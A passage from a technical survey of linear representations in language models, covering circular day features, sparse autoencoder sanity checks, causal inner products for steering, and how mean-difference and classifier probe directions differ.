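Frequency may not be the cause of linearity, because nobody trained models on data that differed only in frequency. Models also recall frequent facts better, and in OLMo-7B the causality score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. But a model can recall facts accurately even when the causality score is low. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, while the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model apparently recalls these facts in a way that a single linear map does not capture.

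A relation can also pass this test without a constant difference vector. The matrix *W* can stretch or rotate the subject's vector, so the difference between "France" and "Paris" may not match the difference between "Japan" and "Tokyo".

### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved that next-token prediction can favour linear representations. In their simplified model of language, each token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. As in a real transformer, the probability of a token depends on the inner product of the final activation vector *h* with the token's stored vector *g*. For two tokens this gives

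ln(P(king)/P(queen)) = *h*·(*g*(king) − *g*(queen))

If the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves gender open, then the vectors *g*(king) − *g*(queen) and *g*(man) − *g*(woman) have the same inner product with the *h* of every such context. The two vectors can therefore differ only in components orthogonal to every such *h*.

Equal odds are a strong assumption, since text about medieval politics, for instance, probably favours "king" over "queen" by more than it favours "man" over "woman". The second argument by Jiang and colleagues does not assume equal odds. When a context settles the gender, as "She was crowned" does, "king" should be nearly impossible, so training keeps increasing the inner product of *h* with *g*(queen) − *g*(king). Many different vectors would achieve this, but in a simplified version of the problem with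 fixed context vectors, gradient descent (the usual training method) turns the differences for all such word pairs towards the same direction.

Simulations with three to seven concepts agreed with the theory. The average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though the concepts depended on one another in random ways. In Llama 2-7B, differences between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with those between French and Spanish words and with those for closely related concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

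#### The last layer and the middle layers

Both proofs rely on the inner product between *h* and the token vectors, which exists only at the last layer. A vector from the middle of the model passes through many more non-linear layers before it affects the output. The proofs would still hold if the model stored gender along a curve in the middle layers and straightened that curve by the last layer. Park and colleagues' causal inner product, a rule for measuring angles between concept vectors, is also restricted to the last layer.

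Researchers find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite work in which probes and steering for sentiment were most effective there. They also cite a study of several behaviours, including hallucination and refusal, in which both methods worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. The non-linear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer, the opposite of what one might expect from the proofs. Although they are not proofs, the general efficiency arguments for linearity do apply to middle layers, since each layer begins by computing weighted sums.

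### Circles and shells

The best-known exceptions to one direction per feature are the days of the week and the months of the year, which some language models represent as circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. An automated search for such features found the circles in both GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B.

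#### One day later

The simplest use of difference vectors fails for points on a circle. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), subtracting each day's position from the next day's gives the following steps.

| Step | Difference vector | Cosine with the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | (−0.38, 0.78) | 1 |
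| Tuesday to Wednesday | (−0.85, 0.19) | 0.62 |
| Wednesday to Thursday | (−0.68, −0.54) | −0.22 |
| Thursday to Friday | (0, −0.87) | −0.90 |
| Friday to Saturday | (0.68, −0.54) | −0.90 |
| Saturday to Sunday | (0.85, 0.19) | −0.22 |
| Sunday to Monday | (0.38, 0.78) | 0.62 |

The steps from one day to the next all have the same length, but each is rotated 51 degrees from the previous one, so the seven average to zero. If a researcher left out the step from Sunday to Monday, the average of the other six would be one sixth of the vector from Monday to Sunday. Adding this "one day later" vector to Monday would move it back towards Sunday.

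The average difference between consecutive days would be zero for any closed loop of seven points, so a zero average is not evidence of a circle. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is still a valid difference vector for that pair, but the same vector does not lead from every day to the next. A linear map can represent "one day later" exactly by rotating the plane one-seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees.

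#### Whether models calculate with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they changed the position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions, so a model can have circles without being able to calculate with them.

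In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers and converting the sum to a month, rather than by rotating the circle of months. To work out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activations that holds the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it complete addition problems with the expected sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases. At the final token, the sum appears around layer 18, and the circle of months appears only at layers 22 to 25.

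The two sets of interventions are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the vector at the token that names the day or month, where the circle may only identify which day or month it is. The model could then look up the corresponding number and add. In that case, editing the circle would change the answer even though the model never calculates by moving around it.

#### Seven points or a ring

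It is also unclear whether the positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day's vector slightly towards its neighbours, which suggests that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also saw these shifts, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. For clock times, the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they pushed a day's vector halfway towards its neighbour, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

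Gupta and colleagues also took excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. The vectors for a given day were widely scattered across excerpts. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven vectors reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The context therefore mostly shifts all seven vectors together, and subtracting one day's vector from another's in the same context cancels that shift.

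These results are consistent with seven ordinary features, one for each day, whose directions lie around a circle, like those for the months in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues. They do not rule out continuous curves for other features, such as years and places, which are not limited to seven separate values as days are.

#### Finding curved features

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a method for finding such curves. The method assumes that the activation vector is a sum *φ*(*z*) + *η*, where *φ*(*z*) traces a curve as the feature *z* varies and *η* contains everything else. It first looks for smooth functions of *z*, not necessarily linear, that a linear readout can predict well from the activations. It then regresses the activations on each function to find the corresponding direction. If *z* has only two values, the result is the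 ordinary difference of means. Like the difference of means, the method assumes that the other features are independent of *z*.

The method found a curve for release year when applied to Llama 2-7B's representations of 29,503 songs, films and books. Linear readouts could roughly separate the decades and also predict the year itself. Modell added the curve's vector for a chosen year, multiplied by 100, to the model's activations at the end of a work's title. This made the model more likely to give a year close to the chosen one. The effect was strongest between about layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20. Such a large multiple makes it harder to tell how the model normally uses the curve.

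#### Features stored by size

A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to read a circular feature. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation whose contents no set of directions can separate. They trained GRU networks to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of each token's contribution.

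Suppose a network adds the first token's vector at full size, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth, like the digits of a decimal number. To read the sequence, it identifies the largest contribution, subtracts it and repeats the process with the remainder. All three tokens can share the same directions, so a probe for the second token would also pick up the much larger first one. Csordás and colleagues compare this encoding to the layers of an onion.

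Networks with 128 or more dimensions represented each position in its own linear subspace. The onion representation refutes the claim that networks always represent features as directions, but it is weak evidence about large transformers because it comes from very small networks on an artificial task.

### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Establishing superposition requires finding more features than dimensions in a single layer. A list of linear features is not enough, because a layer with thousands of dimensions could give each of them its own dimension. GPT-2-small's token embeddings meet the requirement in one sense, since they are 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions and so must overlap. But exactly one of them is active at each position, which is the easiest possible case for superposition, and many tokens may be combinations of a smaller number of features, such as "animal"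 and "plural".

Researchers usually look for features in later layers with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite an activation vector *h* as a sum of a few learned directions:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

The entries of *z*, called latents, far outnumber those of *h*. The rows of the matrix *E* are the readout directions, and the columns of *D* are the representation directions. Training minimises the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Other versions replace the ReLU and penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest latents.

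Many autoencoder latents respond to recognisable things. Lee and colleagues mention one for words that begin with "w" in a small model and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the bridge latent made the model write about the bridge. A typical autoencoder for a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents, and almost all of them are active at least occasionally.

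The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, so that figure is not a count of the model's features. An autoencoder can also split one feature among several latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to capture a curved feature. A compact group of latents can span the space that contains the whole curve, or many latents can each cover one short stretch of it. In the second case, a single feature such as the release year could look like dozens of features.

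#### Tests with known features and random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, the fourth type found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

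With thousands of directions in 100 dimensions, many combinations of them come close to any given vector, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even if it has learned the wrong directions.

Nobody knows the true feature directions in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues used a control in which each column of *D* started at a random vector and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with that vector throughout training. This constraint hardly lowered the usual scores, though it should have lowered them considerably if they measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's features.

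| Measure | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The constraint leaves more room for learning than "close to random" suggests. A unit vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature would be a substantial resemblance.

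Fixing the columns completely is a cleaner control, and it made a bigger difference. The variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from over 0.7 to around 0.6. Concept detection remained as good as before in one comparison, at 0.70, but it depends on the readout directions in *E*, which were still trained. When *E* was random and fixed instead, the score was 0.65, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

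Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Good scores on those tests do not establish that the model uses the directions a sparse autoencoder finds. More specific evidence can still support an individual latent. For example, changing the Golden Gate Bridge latent changed the output in the expected way, which is some evidence that the model uses that direction. But a large dictionary of interpretable latents is, on its own, little evidence of how many features a model has.

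### Evidence from scaling laws

The way language models' prediction loss falls with size provides another kind of evidence. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, argues that superposition can make loss fall rapidly, following a power law, for many kinds of data, and that this may help explain the scaling laws of real models.

As in the toy networks, doubling the width of a layer that represents all features roughly halves the loss due to interference. If the layer instead gives each of the *d* most common features its own dimension and drops the rest, its loss is the total frequency of the dropped features, assuming all features matter equally when present. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^*a*, with *a* above 1, this total shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*^(*a*−1). For *a* = 1.1, doubling the width would reduce the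 loss by only 7%.

The roughly inverse relation between width and loss that Liu and colleagues found in language models therefore fits superposition. It would also fit a layer without superposition if feature frequencies fell as 1/*i*², and nobody knows how they fall in a language model. Wider models also usually have more layers and train on more data, both of which lower the loss too.

### Stating claims that can fail

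To make claims about linearity testable, Lee and colleagues define separately when a representation has formed and when the model uses it. Each definition applies to one model, layer, feature and dataset. A representation has formed if some linear function of the activations predicts the feature on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses it if a specified change to the representation causes the corresponding change in the output. Shi and colleagues divide claims about features more finely, into six levels from the presence of a feature to an explanation of the network's computation.

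A claim that a model represents months on a circle needs to specify the token and layer, because the result can depend on where one looks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle is present at the token that names the month but not at the final token in layer 18, where the model adds the numbers. Results for one model may also not hold for another, and most of this evidence comes from open models released in 2024 or earlier.

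This definition of formation is a version of the readout reading, so researchers who want to subtract activations need to test separately whether the step is the same in different contexts.

No single claim of this kind can establish superposition, which requires more than *d* features to have formed in the same layer of the same model on the same data. Lee and colleagues list twelve studies that support linear representations, but these cover many models and layers, so their features can't be counted toward the same total. Sparse autoencoders supply tens of thousands of candidate features for a single layer, but each would need one test of whether it has formed and another of whether the model uses it.

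## Counterfactual pairs of words and images

We can't check that two inputs differ in only one feature, because nobody can list all of a model's features. Park and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by defining features through the words a model outputs. They call such a feature a concept and specify it by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. Their proofs apply only to the last layer of a language model, where activations determine the output words by a simple formula.

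### Context vectors and word vectors

The last layer involves two sets of vectors. The context vector *h* is the final activation vector for the text so far, and each token *y* in the vocabulary has a fixed word vector *g*(*y*). The softmax function converts their inner products into probabilities:

P(*y*) = exp(*h*·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*h*·*g*(*z*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *z*

In a comparison of two words the denominator cancels, which gives the formula that Jiang and colleagues also used:

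ln(P(queen)/P(king)) = *h*·(*g*(queen) − *g*(king))

The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Park and colleagues use this formula to connect three things that people mean by a linear representation:

- The word differences *g*(queen) − *g*(king), *g*(woman) − *g*(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector *r*.
- A linear function of *h* measures the concept.
- Adding some vector *w* to *h* changes the concept and leaves alone every concept that can vary independently of it. Such concepts are called causally separable, and gender and language are an example.

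Suppose the word differences share a direction *r*, so that *g*(queen) − *g*(king) = *αr*, where *α* can differ between pairs. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" then equal *α* times *h*·*r*, which is linear in the context vector *h*. So *r* is a readout direction for context vectors, even though it comes from word vectors.

The steering vector comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". A pair counts only if it raises the odds of the female word and leaves the odds for every separable concept unchanged, for example the odds of a French word against its English translation. By the log-odds formula, the difference between the two context vectors then has a positive inner product with the readout direction for gender and an inner product of 0 with the one for language. If all such differences are multiples of one vector *w*, then

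*w*·*r* > 0 and *w*·*r*′ = 0 for the readout direction *r*′ of every separable concept

Adding *cw* to *h* therefore changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by *cα*(*w*·*r*) and doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" against "king". An exact linear readout has to meet the same conditions, apart from scale.

### Turning a readout direction into a steering vector

Pairs of words are easy to collect, but pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept are hard to find, so it would be convenient to compute *w* from *r*. Using *r* itself as the steering vector generally fails. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting *r* to *w* works in every coordinate system without additional structure, such as an inner product.

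The problem appears even in a vocabulary of four words with two-dimensional vectors. Suppose "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "King" at (0.6, 0.8) and "Queen" at (1.6, 0.8). The readout direction is (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but also raises the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 0.6.

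Park and colleagues solve this by replacing the inner product *a*·*b* with *a*·*Mb*, where *M* is symmetric and *a*·*Ma* is positive for every nonzero *a*. This is a causal inner product if the readout directions *r* and *r*′ of any two separable concepts are orthogonal under it, meaning *r*·*Mr*′ = 0. The vector *w* = *Mr* then meets both conditions for a steering vector.

To estimate *M*, they assume that one concept tells us little about a separable one when we draw a word at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French, for instance, hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every token counted equally, this means that *w*·*Cw*′ = 0. Substituting *w* = *Mr* gives *r*·*MCMr*′ = 0. When *M* is the inverse of *C*, the product *MCM* equals *M*, so this is the same as the orthogonality condition. The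 steering vector is then

*w* = *C*⁻¹*r*

In the four-word example, *C*⁻¹*r* for gender is (4, −3). Adding it raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 4 and leaves those of "King" against "king" unchanged (2.4 − 2.4 = 0).

The recipe depends on the vocabulary. If "Queen" were missing, it would give (6, −0.75), which raises the log-odds of "King" half as much as those of "queen". Other matrices besides the inverse covariance also satisfy the assumptions. Requiring *d* concepts to be orthogonal leaves *d* numbers free, and Park and colleagues concede that they have no principle for choosing them. But *C*⁻¹ has one clear advantage over the ordinary inner product, which is that multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the context vectors to match leaves the inner products between word differences unchanged.

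This conversion uses the same matrix in every context. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that one fixed geometry is not enough. For example, after "He is my", a vector that moves probability from "father" to "mother" should not make "friend" more likely. Their method, dual steering, averages the word vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, adds the readout direction to this average, and finds the context vector that produces the new average. For a small step, this amounts to adding *C*ₕ⁻¹*r* to *h*, where *C*ₕ is the covariance of the word vectors with the same weights. If all words were equally likely, *C*ₕ would equal *C*, so the two methods would agree.

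In one example with Gemma-3-4B, the goal was to turn verbs such as "maintain" into third-person forms such as "maintains". Adding the readout direction directly moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it mostly from the base verbs to the third-person forms.

### Tests on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Most concepts came from a standard set of analogies, such as verb to past tense, country to capital and male to female. Four were translations between languages, and one paired common words with rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which excluded words such as "princess" that the model splits in two. Some tokens also serve several purposes, which adds noise that the researchers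 could not remove. For example, the French word "est" is the same token that begins "estuary".

For each pair, the researchers estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs and measured how far the held-out pair's difference extended along it. They did the same with 100,000 random pairs of words as a baseline. The held-out differences were much better aligned with the concept's direction than the random ones for every concept except thing to part (for example, "bus" and "seats").

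This comparison is weaker evidence for parallel pairs than it may seem. The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so with enough pairs the result hardly depends on which word is matched with which. The thing-to-colour relation passed, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", but its pairs all end in a colour word, so their differences would share a component even if the model did not connect ants with black. Seats and other parts have less in common with one another, which may be why the relation between things and their parts failed.

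To test whether a direction can measure a concept, the researchers computed the French-to-Spanish direction from 35 word pairs and applied it to about 430 passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The readings were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish, while the male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages. The passages were not matched across languages and had not been used to find the direction.

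The steering experiment used 15 contexts in which the model's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding *C*⁻¹*r* for gender raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" roughly unchanged. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" was the most likely continuation of "Long live the", and at 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five.

At the last layer, adding a vector changes the log-odds between two given words by exactly the same amount in every context, so the 15 contexts are not 15 separate confirmations. The full list of likely words does depend on the context, and those results were less clean. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word when the vector was added at a strength of 0.2 was "her", which is female but ungrammatical.

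The causal inner products between different concepts were mostly close to 0, and the exceptions often made sense. The ten concepts about word endings, most of them verb forms, overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. To the researchers' surprise, the ordinary inner product gave similar results in Llama 2, but in Google's Gemma-2B only the causal inner product produced a sensible pattern.

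### Concepts without an opposite

The concept "is an animal" has no natural opposite, so no list of word pairs defines it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore use sets of words instead of pairs in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Lee and colleagues raise the same difficulty of finding an opposite for the Golden Gate Bridge feature found by a sparse autoencoder.

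A vector that makes animals more likely should not favour dogs over cats, so every animal word must have the same inner product with it. Non-animal words should have an inner product of 0. These requirements leave the vector's length open, so Park and colleagues set it equal to the inner product that animal words have with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Once the lengths are fixed, subtracting the vector for "mammal" from the one for "bird" gives a direction from mammals to birds. Steering towards animals should not affect the choice between mammals and birds, so the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to that difference. By the same reasoning, the "animal" vector should be orthogonal to the "mammal" vector minus the "animal" vector.

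Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scaled the readings so that the ideal value was 1. For most noun categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0.

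Steering from plants towards animals raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the standard deviation for reptiles against mammals was 1.22, so many individual word pairs shifted noticeably in one direction or the other.

### The whitening objection

Using *C*⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary inner products. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal, whether or not the model has learned anything.

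If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the word vectors orthogonal. Suppose six tokens have orthogonal unit vectors *a* to *f*, the first three tokens are called "bleggs", and the first of those is also called a "lant". With the scaling that the theory requires, the vector for "blegg" is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 and the vector for "lant" is *a*. The "blegg" vector is then orthogonal to the difference between the "lant" and "blegg" vectors, because their inner product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The theory predicts the same result for animals and mammals, even though "blegg" and "lant" are meaningless categories.

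Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and 256,000 tokens, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly so, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on five categories of about a hundred random objects each, and the plots looked like those for animals. Plots made with random, untrained word vectors did too. Golechha and colleagues also found that "joy" and "sadness" were orthogonal, although they expected the two to point in opposite directions.

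The joy example is the least convincing part of the objection. A context about a family reunion might make both words more likely, and the model would then need two features rather than one feature with two ends. The other tests are a serious problem for anyone who treats orthogonality as evidence about meaning. For instance, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near 0 as a sign that two language concepts are approximately separable. If values near 0 are the default, most of the information is in the large values.

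The objection does not explain why held-out word differences line up with the others. Whitening would make random vectors unrelated rather than parallel, and the random word pairs in the Llama 2 test went through the same transformation. For the same reason, the objection does not explain the overlaps among the verb forms and among the language pairs.

Park and colleagues also checked the hierarchy against shuffled word vectors. When they used all of each category's words, the shuffled vectors gave the predicted orthogonality too, because every mammal word is also an animal word. They then drew 70% of the words separately for each category, so that the mammal words were no longer a subset of the animal words. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, but the cosine for the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2, so the hierarchy isn't entirely an artefact. This control adds little beyond the test on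 held-out words, which had already shown that a vector estimated from some animal words also detects others.

*C*⁻¹*r* can still be a good steering vector. If whitening makes most concepts nearly orthogonal, steering along one will have little effect on most others, which is the method's purpose. But small side effects are then weak evidence that the model itself represents the concepts separately.

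### More separable concepts than dimensions

Strict orthogonality also conflicts with superposition. At most *d* directions can be mutually orthogonal under any inner product, so if there are more than *d* separable concepts, some of them must overlap whatever *M* is.

A steering vector that meets the exact definition may then not exist. If the readout directions are the three at 120 degrees from the earlier example, only the zero vector is orthogonal to two of them, so no intervention can change the third concept alone.

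When features overlap, a pair that differs only in feature *i* can fail Park and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual pair. Subtracting the pair still gives *w*ᵢ, but the definition requires the output odds for every separable concept to stay the same, and *w*ᵢ shifts some of those odds.

10,000 separable concepts can still be nearly orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions. The Welch bound requires at least one pair to overlap by 0.012 or more, which is too small to notice in a table of 27 concepts. The near-zero values in Llama 2 are therefore compatible with either heavy superposition or none. Steering could still have many small side effects. If the intended effect has size 1, the squares of the side effects on the other 9,999 concepts would sum to at least 1.44 on average.

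### Concepts that no single word expresses

No single word makes "The earth is flat" false, so word pairs cannot define truthfulness. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, go back to pairs of whole prompts. They subtract the activations within each pair, scale each difference to length 1 and add the results. The direction of this sum is the best estimate of the common direction if the scaled differences scatter evenly around it. They point out that word pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over other pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", should remove the differences in first letter and card rank.

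In Llama 2 chat models, measuring length before or after whitening gave nearly the same direction as the plain mean difference, especially from the middle layers onwards, even with only six pairs. The word vectors in these models already vary by similar amounts in most directions, so whitening changes little. That would also explain why the ordinary inner product worked in Llama 2 but not in Gemma.

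Nguyen and Leng repeated the "king" and "queen" experiment using differences between the activations for single-word prompts, and the log-odds moved as intended. The first principal component of the same data moved them the wrong way, though this may be partly because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

This method has a wider scope than the 2023 definition, but it does not require separable concepts to stay unchanged. It only assumes that the differences centre on the desired concept, so it does not exclude confounds such as length.

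### Matching images

Because exact pairs of photographs are rare, Sonthalia and colleagues made approximate ones in their 2026 study of 46 image models. They grouped the images for each of ten concepts by appearance. For the change from two to three, the groups were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each group, they matched each image of "two" with one of "three" to minimise the total distance between the activation vectors. The assumption is that images with nearby vectors are alike in other respects.

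They then took the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the average of the other difference vectors in its group, and compared it with cosines for random pairs of images. The cosines exceeded the random baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. When the average came from a different group, they exceeded it in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests.

| Change | Tests across groups that beat the baseline |
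|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

The 99.1% figure is less impressive than it looks, because any model that separates twos from threes would probably pass the test. The random pairs were also not matched in the same way. Matching does not affect the average difference, but it shortens the individual differences and so raises their cosines. If each difference contained a common step of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3, its cosine with the common step would typically be 0.32. Halving the unrelated part through better matching would raise the cosine to 0.55.

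The comparisons between groups are more informative, and their results differ greatly between models. In an image classifier trained on labelled pictures, 8 of the 12 comparisons for the change from two to three were indistinguishable from chance. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, all 12 exceeded the baseline, but with cosines of only 0.08 to 0.29. In SigLIP, a similar model, the cosine between dots and spheres reached 0.54. Captions may help because they use the same word, "three", for fingers and for spheres.

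Sonthalia and colleagues conclude that many models learn the same concept several times, once for each kind of image. Low cosines between groups could also arise because the images' appearance changes along with the concept. In every pair, turning a handwritten 2 into a 3 changes the strokes, and turning two fingers into three adds a finger. Suppose all groups share a "two to three" step of length 1, and each group adds its own change in appearance, of length 3 and orthogonal to everything else. The average differences for two groups would then have a cosine of only 0.1, although the model represents the number in the same direction in both.

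## Probing experiments: mean differences and trained classifiers

A researcher with activations for true and false statements can subtract one group's mean from the other's, or train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The two methods often give quite different vectors, even with unlimited data and no confounds. The mean difference estimates a representation direction, while the classifier's weights are a readout direction, which depends on everything else that varies in the activations.

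### The best readout for two groups

Suppose the activations in two groups follow normal distributions with means *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻ and the same covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how the entries vary together within a group. Write *δ* for the mean difference *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻. The probability density at *h* in a group with mean *μ* is proportional to

exp(−½(*h* − *μ*)·*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*))

The ratio of the two densities determines which group *h* probably came from. In the logarithm of this ratio, the term *h*·*Σ*⁻¹*h* occurs once for each group and cancels, which leaves

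ln(*p*⁺(*h*)/*p*⁻(*h*)) = *h*·*Σ*⁻¹*δ* + constant

The best possible classifier therefore compares a linear reading with a threshold, and its readout direction is

*r* = *Σ*⁻¹*δ*

This is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Marks and Tegmark (2023) proved in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the same direction under these assumptions if it has unlimited data. When the distributions are not normal, *r* still gives the largest gap between the group means relative to the spread of the readings, though another classifier may make fewer errors.

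Park and colleagues' steering formula also multiplies by an inverse covariance, but it makes the reverse conversion, from a readout direction to a steering vector, and uses the covariance of word vectors instead of activations.

#### A classifier that tilts

Suppose truth has the direction (1, 0) and formality of tone has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Formality varies independently of truth with a variance of 1, and each entry also has random noise with a variance of 0.04. The mean difference *δ* between true and false statements is (1, 0), which is the truth direction. The covariance matrix *Σ* has rows (0.40, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.68), so *Σ*⁻¹*δ* is proportional to (1, −0.71), which is 35 degrees from the truth direction.

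| Vector | Gap between groups, in standard deviations | Accuracy as a classifier | Change in formality when the vector raises truth by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1.6 | 79% | 0 |
| Best classifier, (1, −0.71) | 4.0 | 98% | −0.58 |

Each unit of formality adds 0.6 to a reading along (1, 0), which is often enough to make a false statement look true. The classifier tilts away from the formality direction until a unit of formality adds only about 0.04. It stops short of (1, −0.75), where the interference would vanish, because that direction would pick up slightly more noise.

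The tilt usually makes the classifier's direction better than the mean difference for detection but worse for intervention. Adding the classifier's direction, (1, −0.71), to an activation vector has the same effect as adding 1.53 units of truth and removing 0.88 units of formality, whereas adding the mean difference changes only truth.

The classifier can lose its advantage on new data, because it cancels only the features that varied in its training data. If formality stopped varying and a feature with the direction (0.6, −0.8) began to vary, each unit of that feature would add 1.16 to the classifier's reading but only 0.6 to a reading along the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied *Σ*⁻¹ when they tested a probe on the dataset it came from, and used the plain mean difference on other datasets. The covariance is also much harder to estimate than the mean difference, because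 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries instead of 4,096.

### True and false statements in Llama 2

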